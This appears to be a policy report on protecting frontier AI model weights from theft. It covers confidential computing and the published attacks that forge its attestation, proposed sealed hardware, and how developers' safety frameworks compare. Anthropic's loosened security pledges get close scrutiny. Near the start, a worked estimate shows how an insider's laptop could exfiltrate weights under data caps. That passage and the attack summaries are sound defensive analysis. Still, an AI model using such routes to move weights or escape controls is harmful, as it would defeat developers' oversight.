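| Working through the engineer's own laptop | Privileged logins expire after an hour | Slowed |
| Requesting the weights in the engineer's name | A second person has to approve | Stopped, if that person checks |
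| Copying the weights to an outside storage account | Storage rules block it | Stopped |
| Sending the weights out over a permitted connection | A cap on outgoing data, and monitoring | Slowed |

The thief's best approach is to control the laptop and wait until the engineer needs the weights for real work. The second person will then be approving a genuine request, and the thief can use the access until it expires. If access lasts four hours and the company caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the thief gets about 1.7 gigabytes per session. Stealing one terabyte would take about 600 sessions, or 43 if the thief could compress the weights by a factor of 14. The theft would go faster if the thief could copy the weights elsewhere inside the company and send them out gradually, so the company also has to control where employees can store them.

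Most of these controls won't stop the engineer from stealing the weights, because the engineer already has the key, an approved laptop and a plausible reason. Only the second person, the storage rules, the cap and the monitoring still protect the weights. This helps explain why Anthropic doesn't promise in its standard to stop insiders who can request access to the weights.

### How confidential computing works

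Access rules depend on software, and whoever administers a machine can usually change its software. In a rented data center, the administrators work for another company. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and on the network, but not while the model is running. Confidential computing is supposed to fill that gap. In a typical design:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the data center and keeps the key on a separate server.
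2. A server in the data center starts a protected virtual machine, which is a simulated computer walled off from the rest of the server. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software that the machine loads.
3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a secret built into the chip. This proof of what is running is known as attestation. The AI chips provide a similar proof.
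4. The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If they match, it sends the key to the protected machine.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights, loads them into the protected memory of the AI chips and runs the model. The answers leave in encrypted form.

An administrator who copies the stored file gets only scrambled data. If the administrator changes the software, its fingerprint changes too, and the key server does not send the key. The thief in the engineer's account faces the same barriers, unless the thief can also get malicious software approved. But attestation only proves which software is running, so the key server will still send the key if the approved software has a flaw that exposes the weights.

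Nvidia has built confidential computing into two generations of its AI chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of how fast language models run under this protection, reports that the first generation ran heavy computation at close to normal speed but moved data more slowly. According to the agenda *AI Security Priorities*, Microsoft and OpenAI are working together to bring confidential computing to deployed models, as are Amazon and Anthropic. The experts behind the agenda ranked it fourth in importance among their priorities.

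The agenda also describes a large gap between demonstrations and working services. Developers have to manage keys for many machines, and their engineers have to diagnose failures without looking inside the machines. Most work so far covers finished models, although training clusters hold equally sensitive copies of the weights.

### What the cloud operator can still see and do

The operator still starts the protected machines and decides which chips they get. The operator also manages the connections between chips on the newer Nvidia system described in *The Serialized Bridge*. The developer can check that the chips are in protected mode and that the connections appear healthy, but can't stop the operator from switching the machines off.

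The operator may also learn something by watching how a protected machine uses shared parts of the processor. *TDXRay* (2026), a paper by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research center CISPA and Google, showed that a malicious operator could infer sensitive data this way. Intel replied that software inside the protected machine can prevent this if its programmers follow Intel's guidance. AMD said such techniques are known, documented and outside what its product is meant to stop. They probably threaten small secrets, such as keys, more than terabytes of weights.

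Attestation also does not show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. If a developer's key server had the same weakness, it might send the key to the wrong machine.

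### How researchers have broken the protection

Since the fall of 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated the Intel and AMD technology that protects virtual machines. This matters for weights even though they are on AI chips most of the time, because the decryption key usually passes through the main processor.

| Attack | Made public | Affected chips | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved |
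|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Fall 2025 | Intel and AMD, with older memory | A device fitted inside the server | Read and changed protected memory on Intel |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD, with current memory | A device fitted inside the server, and control of its operating system | Stole Intel signing keys and forged attestation |
| Attack on AMD's Milan chips | May 2026 | Older AMD | Software only | Extracted a root secret |
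| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD, with current memory | One brief visit to fit a device, and control of the server's software | Read protected memory and forged attestation on Intel |
| Mior | November 2026 | AMD | Control of the server's basic software, and a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed protected memory and forged attestation |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD | Control of the software that runs the virtual machines | Recovered an encryption key |

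The physical attacks are cheap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that cost less than $1,000 to build, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The parts for the device described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) cost $159.

Getting to the server is harder. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, notes that machines in guarded data centers are better protected because someone has to install the device by hand. That should keep out most criminals. But De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that data-center staff could install it, as could someone who tampers with a server during delivery or a government that demands access. Developers who rent servers want confidential computing partly to protect against data-center staff.

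The chipmakers regard physical attacks as outside the protection they offer. AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) took the same position on the earlier attacks and advised customers to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. It also recommended a stronger memory setting, available on some processors, against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop partly defeats that setting, allowing an attacker to forge attestation but not to read another customer's protected memory.

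The makers stated these limits in advance, Intel as early as 2021, but they sell the technology as protection from the cloud operator, who owns the building and can open the servers. They gave up some safeguards so that server chips could protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes in the older PC version. Existing chips will also stay vulnerable. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said it could not correct the encryption with an update.

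AMD has responded differently to the attacks that need only software. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD lists fixes dated August 12 for both attacks, and that further updates are due to reach server makers in November and December. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested only one chip. For Skyfall, the researchers altered the test machine to make its key easier to capture, but they think a real attacker could capture the key without that change.

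A developer can ask for proof that a server has the latest fixes, but that proof can be trusted only if no attacker has the secret used to sign it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted that root secret from AMD's older Milan chips using software alone. Someone who had it could probably make an unpatched or fake machine look up to date.

Forged attestation is more dangerous for weights than a leak from memory, because the developer's key server would send the key to a machine the thief controls. If the same key protects every copy, one forged attestation could unlock the whole model for anyone who has the encrypted file. Chuang and colleagues showed that they could pass off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and run AI workloads without any protection.

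Developers can reduce this risk by sending keys only to particular chips that they know are in guarded buildings, as Chuang and colleagues recommend. Confidential computing is still useful with this restriction because it stops an administrator who merely copies files and an intruder who controls only part of the system. But on present evidence, it would not stop a state that could get someone into the data center.

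### Hardware built only to guard weights

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical design, the secure weight module (SWM), a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the model's computation inside. It accepts requests and returns answers, but it has no command for reading the weights. The SWM is a more detailed version of the special hardware that RAND wanted for SL5.

Even the best confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them may expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. Its chip would keep the weights in a separate store, connected to the working memory only by fixed pathways that don't let the weights out. A second circuit would watch for forbidden operations. Because such a chip is simpler than an ordinary AI chip, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its main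 protections work.

Banks and other companies already keep encryption keys in sealed devices, but those contain fairly simple chips. An SWM would need a powerful AI accelerator, which gives off much more heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that the enclosure would have to release this heat without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure could also erase the weights and keys if it detected a break-in.

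The agenda lists several other unsolved problems:

- Existing standards for tamper resistance were not written with the most capable states in mind. Leading firms estimate that protection against them would take 18 months to four years to develop.
- Nobody has yet worked out how to limit what a model's answers reveal about it. A rival could still distill a model inside a perfect module.
- Someone has to create, hold and replace the keys. With confidential computing this job usually falls to the chipmaker, which may not be acceptable for the most sensitive models.
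- The module has to run large models without losing much speed. The agenda suggests a loss of less than 10% as a target.

The complete module is "likely several years away from production readiness", according to the agenda. If work on tamper resistance had started when the agenda came out in July 2026, that part would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030, and engineers would still have to combine it with the new chip.

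An SWM would protect only the copies inside it. The proposed chip runs finished models, but training has to change the weights and some research has to examine them. A developer that served every customer from sealed modules would still need other ways to protect the copies its researchers use.

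## What do developers promise, and how do the promises compare?

The law imposes a few duties, but frontier developers otherwise decide for themselves which of these protections to use, and they set out their decisions in safety frameworks. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Eleven of them cover weight security, all except that of Naver, a South Korean internet company.

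Some of the texts have changed since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but kept the framework as the foundation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also updated their frameworks.

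### The main terms

The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA give the terms that METR quoted in December 2025, so some details may be out of date. The attackers listed in Anthropic's row are taken from its 2025 standard, which Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain or improve on.

| Developer | Text | What calls for stronger security | Attackers it aims to stop | RAND level |
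|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Most attackers, except states that single it out and insiders with the most access | None for itself; roughly SL4 recommended to the whole industry for more capable models |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research | Not specified | None |
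| Google DeepMind | As of December 2025 | Serious help with weapons, hacking or manipulation; faster or automated AI research | Depends on the RAND level | SL2 for weapons, hacking and manipulation; SL3 for faster AI research; SL4 for automated AI research |
| Meta | As of December 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk in hacking or in chemical and biological weapons | Not specified | None |
| xAI | As of December 2025 | No threshold; the promise covers its "critical model information" | Motivated attackers other than states | None |
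| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy | At "high", most cybercrime groups and insiders | None |
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | "Critical" ability in weapons, hacking or automated AI research | Not specified | None |
| NVIDIA | As of December 2025 | Frontier-level abilities, before release | Not specified | None |

The three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, have not published a framework. This makes little difference to theft when they publish a model's weights, but it matters more for models that they have not yet released or that they sell only as a service.

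### Which attackers and insiders count

Anthropic gives the fullest account of which attackers it expects to stop. Its list includes politically motivated hackers, organized crime, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programs that use broad techniques without targeting anyone in particular. It leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and the insiders with the most access.

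Microsoft's written promises go further. For a model with "high" risk, it promises protection against most cybercrime groups and against "insider threats". The terms that METR quotes make no exception for people with the most access, which would put the promise close to RAND's SL3. But without a definition of "insider threats", outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft means to stop an engineer who handles the weights every day. For "critical" models, Microsoft expects to need hardened workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. RAND asks for similar measures at SL4. Microsoft adds that these practices need more work before they can protect such models.

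Google DeepMind recommends only SL2, which is not meant to stop crime syndicates or deliberate insiders, for a model that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore aims higher for a model that could help novices make biological weapons. Google DeepMind aims higher for AI research, recommending SL3 once a model substantially speeds up AI development, while Anthropic names no level in the plan for its own models. These are minimum levels, and Google may protect its weights much better than its framework requires.

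Meta's terms mostly limit how many people can use a model. If the risk is "high", only a core research team gets access, and if it is "critical", only a small number of experts do. Meta promises to prevent the theft of a critical-risk model as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The second condition is a large loophole, because strong security is expensive and slows research. For models with "moderate" risk, security depends on how Meta plans to release them, which is reasonable for a company that publishes some of its weights.

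xAI says it already has security good enough to stop a motivated attacker who isn't a state. In METR's comparison, it is also the only company to include distillation in its terms on weight security. Amazon describes its existing controls in some detail, including isolated networks, encrypted checkpoints and physical security keys for engineers, but not whom they should stop. NVIDIA promises to limit access to essential staff and to have "rigorous security protocols" in place.

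### Why the standards do not line up

The frameworks are hard to compare because the companies describe security in different ways. Google DeepMind mostly names a level on RAND's scale, OpenAI lists types of controls, and Anthropic says what a developer should be able to argue about its security.

A RAND level is the easiest of these for an outsider to interpret, because RAND described both the attacker and the measures for each level. However, Google DeepMind treats the levels as goals or principles and expects the measures behind them to change substantially, so it could say it meets SL2 without having taken every measure RAND lists.

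OpenAI groups its controls under six headings: threat modeling and risk management, layered defenses, access management, secure software development and suppliers, day-to-day security operations, and auditing and transparency. An auditor can confirm that a control exists without learning whether a criminal gang could get past it. AI Lab Watch considers the descriptions too vague for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI is meeting them, and guesses that they amount to SL2 or slightly better.

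Anthropic has moved away from listing specific security controls. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still carries an October 2024 description of 17 types of planned control, which mentions decoy weights and sweeps of Anthropic's offices for listening devices. Anthropic called those plans non-binding. In its current policy, it calls fixed lists for future models "overly rigid" and instead asks for a strong argument that theft won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This lets Anthropic replace a control that stops working, but experts could disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that problem and would like outside bodies to judge such arguments.

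Two companies can also use the same number for very different levels of security. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has its own four-level scale. Its level 2 is meant to make theft highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored organizations, which is far more than RAND expects of SL2.

The thresholds differ as much as the standards do. For AI research, OpenAI's "High" threshold is the easiest to reach. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI's security controls apply once a model is as useful as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires a superhuman research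 agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. A model that tripled the pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching "Critical" at OpenAI.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. That makes sense for catching runaway progress, but it makes the test a poor trigger for security, because a thief would get the same automated researcher whether or not Anthropic's own progress had sped up.

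Anthropic's policy also has no separate threshold for hacking, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have one. This makes little difference as long as Anthropic's best hacking models also cross its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. But a specialized hacking model might not cross that threshold, so the policy might not require stronger security for it.

OpenAI has a threshold for hacking ability, but its 2025 framework does not specify the security that a "Critical" model needs. OpenAI said then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first "Critical" model. With suitable tools, Astra can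 find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the model required stronger safeguards, but outsiders can't use the 2025 framework to judge whether Astra's weights are secure enough.

### Unreleased models and partners' data centers

Thieves can steal a model long before its release, so protection that starts at release may come too late. OpenAI's framework requires security controls while a "High" model is in development. Microsoft gives baseline protection to any model that its first round of tests flags for closer study, and NVIDIA restricts access before release. Amazon already uses controls during development and adds more once it decides that a model has crossed a threshold.

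Before Google DeepMind makes large-scale internal use of a model that has crossed one of its AI research thresholds, it reviews the model's safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. This review deals mainly with misuse and misbehavior of the model. Security against theft has its own recommended levels.

Anthropic's promise to maintain its protections depends on what a model can do, but its duty to report on unreleased models is narrower. Its regular Risk Reports must cover an unreleased model if it could pose much greater risks from sabotage or automated research than earlier models. At a minimum, this includes any model doing large-scale research entirely on its own. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an unreleased model poses such risks. A large improvement in an unreleased model's ability to design biological weapons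 would not by itself trigger either duty, even though the model's theft could be very dangerous.

Of the weight-security terms METR quotes, only Anthropic's cover partners' sites. The 2025 standard requires Anthropic to document how a model will be protected in a partner's environment, where the safeguards may differ. Under the current policy, a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, also reviews major contracts, such as those with companies that host Anthropic's models.

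The cloud companies' own frameworks don't fill this gap. Amazon's thresholds, for example, apply only to Amazon's own models, so the security of Claude's weights in Amazon's data centers depends on Amazon's contract with Anthropic, which isn't public.

### Who checks, and what happens when a company falls short

All 12 frameworks in METR's comparison provide for some kind of oversight, but most of it is internal. Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements. Staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time without finding out whether an intruder could reach the weights.

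Anthropic also plans to have outside experts review the substance of its Risk Reports, but it must do so in only two situations. One is when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of Anthropic's board, requests a review. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

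An internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI approves the descriptions of how a model might cause severe harm. OpenAI's framework also promises public summaries of security audits, though AI Lab Watch says OpenAI has ignored similar commitments before. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the advisory group. The institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. It also recommends that Meta set up a way to audit its framework.

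If a company can't meet its own standard, the strongest response is to stop developing or deploying the model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Halting development matters more for preventing theft, because the weights can be stolen even if the company never releases the model. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks had conditions only for halting deployment. Meta said in its framework that it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a "critical" risk.

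According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their danger thresholds. In most circumstances, Anthropic must now either keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or track the changes and report them, usually in the next Risk Report. It should also try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Anthropic would therefore disclose a security lapse, possibly months later, and decide for itself whether to pause. If it mainly justifies going ahead by citing the risk from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

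### What the promises allow if competitors are careless

The three leading developers all say that their protections may depend on what others do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another company has built or released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

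Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it may not adopt them unless other developers do. It stresses this especially for SL4, which it says the field must take on "as a whole".

Anthropic used to say it might lower its requirements if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. Its current policy separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own plan is stricter than its recommendation to the industry, which asks only for precautions against "opportunistic" theft. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, or automate AI research, it recommends roughly SL4 to the industry but doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

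Anthropic does make firmer promises for two situations:

- If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is well protected, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay its own work until it does.

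The companies' argument is convincing when several of them have equally capable models. Thieves can steal the least protected one, so extra security at a single developer does little to stop them from getting the capability. The argument is much less convincing for a company in the lead, because thieves can't steal an equivalent model elsewhere. Anthropic's first promise addresses that case.

Both promises depend on evidence that Anthropic may never get. Companies don't always reveal their best internal models, so the leading company may not know that it is ahead. AI Lab Watch also points out that a company can't simply choose to demonstrate its security level, and that its rivals would reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Until outsiders can verify security, Anthropic could seldom be confident that every competitor was well protected.

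### How outsiders grade the frameworks

METR records which elements each framework contains but gives no scores, so a detailed promise and a vague one both count as covering weight security.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, December 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It includes supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

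A company that adopted the best promise made by any AI company on each criterion would have scored 54%, triple the median. An unfair comparison with older industries therefore can't be the only reason for the low scores. In risk treatment, the category that includes security against theft, the median was 21%, and adopting the best promises would also have raised the score to 54%.

The team found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left important decisions open, including whether to pause. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal auditing. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard to say how much security is enough.

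Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company with excellent security and a short document would score badly. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that scored 34%.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers more than the frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3 and the companies' answers to a survey. The experts chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

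| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks, yet neither received an F for frameworks. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. xAI has a framework but got only a D, partly because it has no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions.

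The overall grades are a poor guide to weight security. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about it, and some cover matters unrelated to theft, such as watermarking, military use and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The framework grades are more relevant, though they also cover how companies identify and manage other risks.

Both organizations graded Anthropic highest and found that companies had weakened some commitments over time. Their agreement is good evidence that Anthropic explains its plans better than its competitors do. Neither organization tried to break into a developer's systems, so the grades provide little evidence about whose weights are hardest to steal.

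### Do the plans match the companies' own forecasts?

AI Lab Watch argues that the companies' security plans are far too weak for the AI they expect to build. Its example is a model that helps a developer as much as making its employees ten times faster would. Such a model would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labor. In the blog's view, most developers would agree that this model calls for SL5, but their published plans reach only SL3 or SL4. The blog also predicts that companies will abandon even those plans if they prove too costly.

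Timing is also a problem. AI Lab Watch estimates that a company needs at least a couple of years to reach SL5, and that going faster would be prohibitively expensive. It quotes a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that by 2027 AI will probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. To reach SL5 by then, a company would have had to start by about 2025. AI Lab Watch relies on conversations with security specialists and doesn't claim to know the details, but RAND's 2024 estimate for the missing protections was even longer, at about five years.

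Even if the forecasts are wrong about dates, the planned security level looks too low for the models it would protect. Anthropic wants developers of automated researchers to argue convincingly that theft would not help even users backed by "top-tier states", and says this probably means about SL4. Google DeepMind also recommends SL4 for a model that can replace any of its AI research teams. But SL4 is not meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model when the theft is a top priority for them, and stealing a model that can do the work of a leading developer's whole research staff would almost certainly be a top priority.

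The companies' main reason for not promising more is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers could no longer do safety research at the frontier. AI Lab Watch largely accepts this argument.

The disagreement is about what a company should do in the meantime. AI Lab Watch wants developers to prepare so that they could switch to SL5 quickly, without taking on the full burden of operating at that level now. It suggests starting with the work that future AI won't be able to speed up much. Special buildings and staff with security clearances, which take years to arrange, would be natural candidates. Competition is a weaker excuse for not preparing than for not operating at SL5 now, because much of the preparation would not slow down current research.

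Anthropic's policy commits it to funding and completing "moonshot" research projects on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, and the company said in April 2026 that it had launched them. The policy sets no deadline for the projects and no level of security they should achieve.

AI Lab Watch also asks companies to say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fall short of it. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations come close to meeting the first request. For the second, its Risk Reports must discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether the company believes it meets the recommended standards. So if Anthropic builds a model that can automate AI research before the company reaches SL4, it will have to address the shortfall publicly, but its policy may still allow it to continue.

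## Why did Anthropic change its security commitments?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to pause training if it could not secure its models well enough. The company dropped that rule before the strictest security requirements took effect. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with a list of changes, so its record is the best-documented test of whether an AI company can bind itself to a security standard.

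### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and called it a "public commitment to a concrete framework" that would evolve. The framework defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and each level paired dangerous abilities with the protections a model would need. In its announcement, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if protections fell behind. It repeated this in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government. In remarks for Britain's AI safety summit that year, Anthropic left out the word "implicitly" and said it would not release a dangerous model, or train stronger ones, until the safeguards were in place.

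The first version had one narrow exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. Its announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the new version as "more flexible and nuanced". Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 controls with a description of the result they should achieve, and specified which attackers the standard covered. It also widened the exception so that it could lower its requirements if any competitor reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that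 this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic still opened the document with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

By the spring of 2025, Anthropic's policy required at least ASL-4 security for any model that dramatically sped up AI progress, which Anthropic said would protect the weights against "state-level adversaries". But the company never worked out what ASL-4 involved. It had promised in 2023 to write the ASL-4 measures before reaching ASL-3, but when it turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it still planned to add the details later. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) accused it of releasing a model without meeting requirements it had previously promised. A reader replied that Anthropic might not have broken its word, because it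 had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection. That defense is technical, since the next standard was supposed to be written early so that it would be ready before anyone needed it.

### The insider change of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, about a week before it applied the ASL-3 Security Standard to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard by amending a footnote. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", including anyone who could get access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic was therefore no longer promising to stop an engineer who handled the weights and wanted to sell them to a criminal gang.

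In explaining the change, Anthropic said the main weapons-related danger was that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak seemed likelier to cause this than theft. It said employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. For models that could automate junior research work, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

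The argument about weapons is weak, because stealing the weights takes only one employee and a stolen copy can reach any number of people. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders because, as one commenter on LessWrong noted, criminals often get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access.

The timing suggests that Anthropic lowered the standard to one it could meet. In explaining the change, Anthropic didn't say whether it could have met the earlier standard, so outsiders can't tell.

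### Did Anthropic meet the narrower standard?

Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), argued that Anthropic was falling short even after the change. The standard commits Anthropic to strong protection against corporate espionage teams. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, and if a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, that company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

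Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such an attempt worthwhile within a year. A critic on Twitter thought even that was too high, because the executives could go to prison and the company would lose far more than it gained. This is a good reason not to worry much about the scenario, but it doesn't refute the charge, because Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams whether or not they were likely to try.

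Jason Clinton replied that Anthropic makes no exceptions for its cloud partners. But Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, said the scenario was "out of scope for our RSP" because of the May 2025 change. That is true only if the cloud companies' staff count as insiders.

The text supports Habryka's view that they don't, since Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and covered partners' sites in a separate clause. Karnofsky found it natural to include anyone with authorized access, and pointed to a US government definition that seemed to agree. He added that at this level of ability he was concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that stopping most opportunistic thieves would contain that threat.

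Karnofsky then said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to the systems that process the weights. This undercut his first answer, because most data center managers and executives presumably have no such authorization. On his reading, Anthropic had therefore promised to protect the weights against them. His impression was that it did, but he said he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' security.

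Whether Anthropic broke its promise therefore depends on how well the cloud companies' systems keep out their own staff. Another commenter argued that the systems do this well. Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can reach customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. The attacks on Intel and AMD chips since the fall of 2025 support that general point, although the researchers did not attack Amazon's system. A violation is plausible, but nobody has publicly shown that one occurred.

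Habryka did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and cared more about whether the policy meant "anything at all". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the scope. The current version instead omits the list of attackers and the definition of an insider. It refers readers to the 2025 announcement for details of the ASL-3 protections.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

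Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate protection. It also moved security against state attackers into a set of recommendations for the whole industry, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
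| Models that could help novices make biological weapons | ASL-3 security | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Models that dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Roughly RAND's SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
| If Anthropic can't meet the standard | Equally strong temporary measures or, failing that, deleting the weights; no training of equally capable models until it meets the standard | Disclosing the gap; a required delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

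Anthropic's main reason was competition, since it expected to lose its place at the frontier if it paused alone.

Anthropic also admitted that part of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. A company that paused then would have had little evidence to persuade others to do the same.

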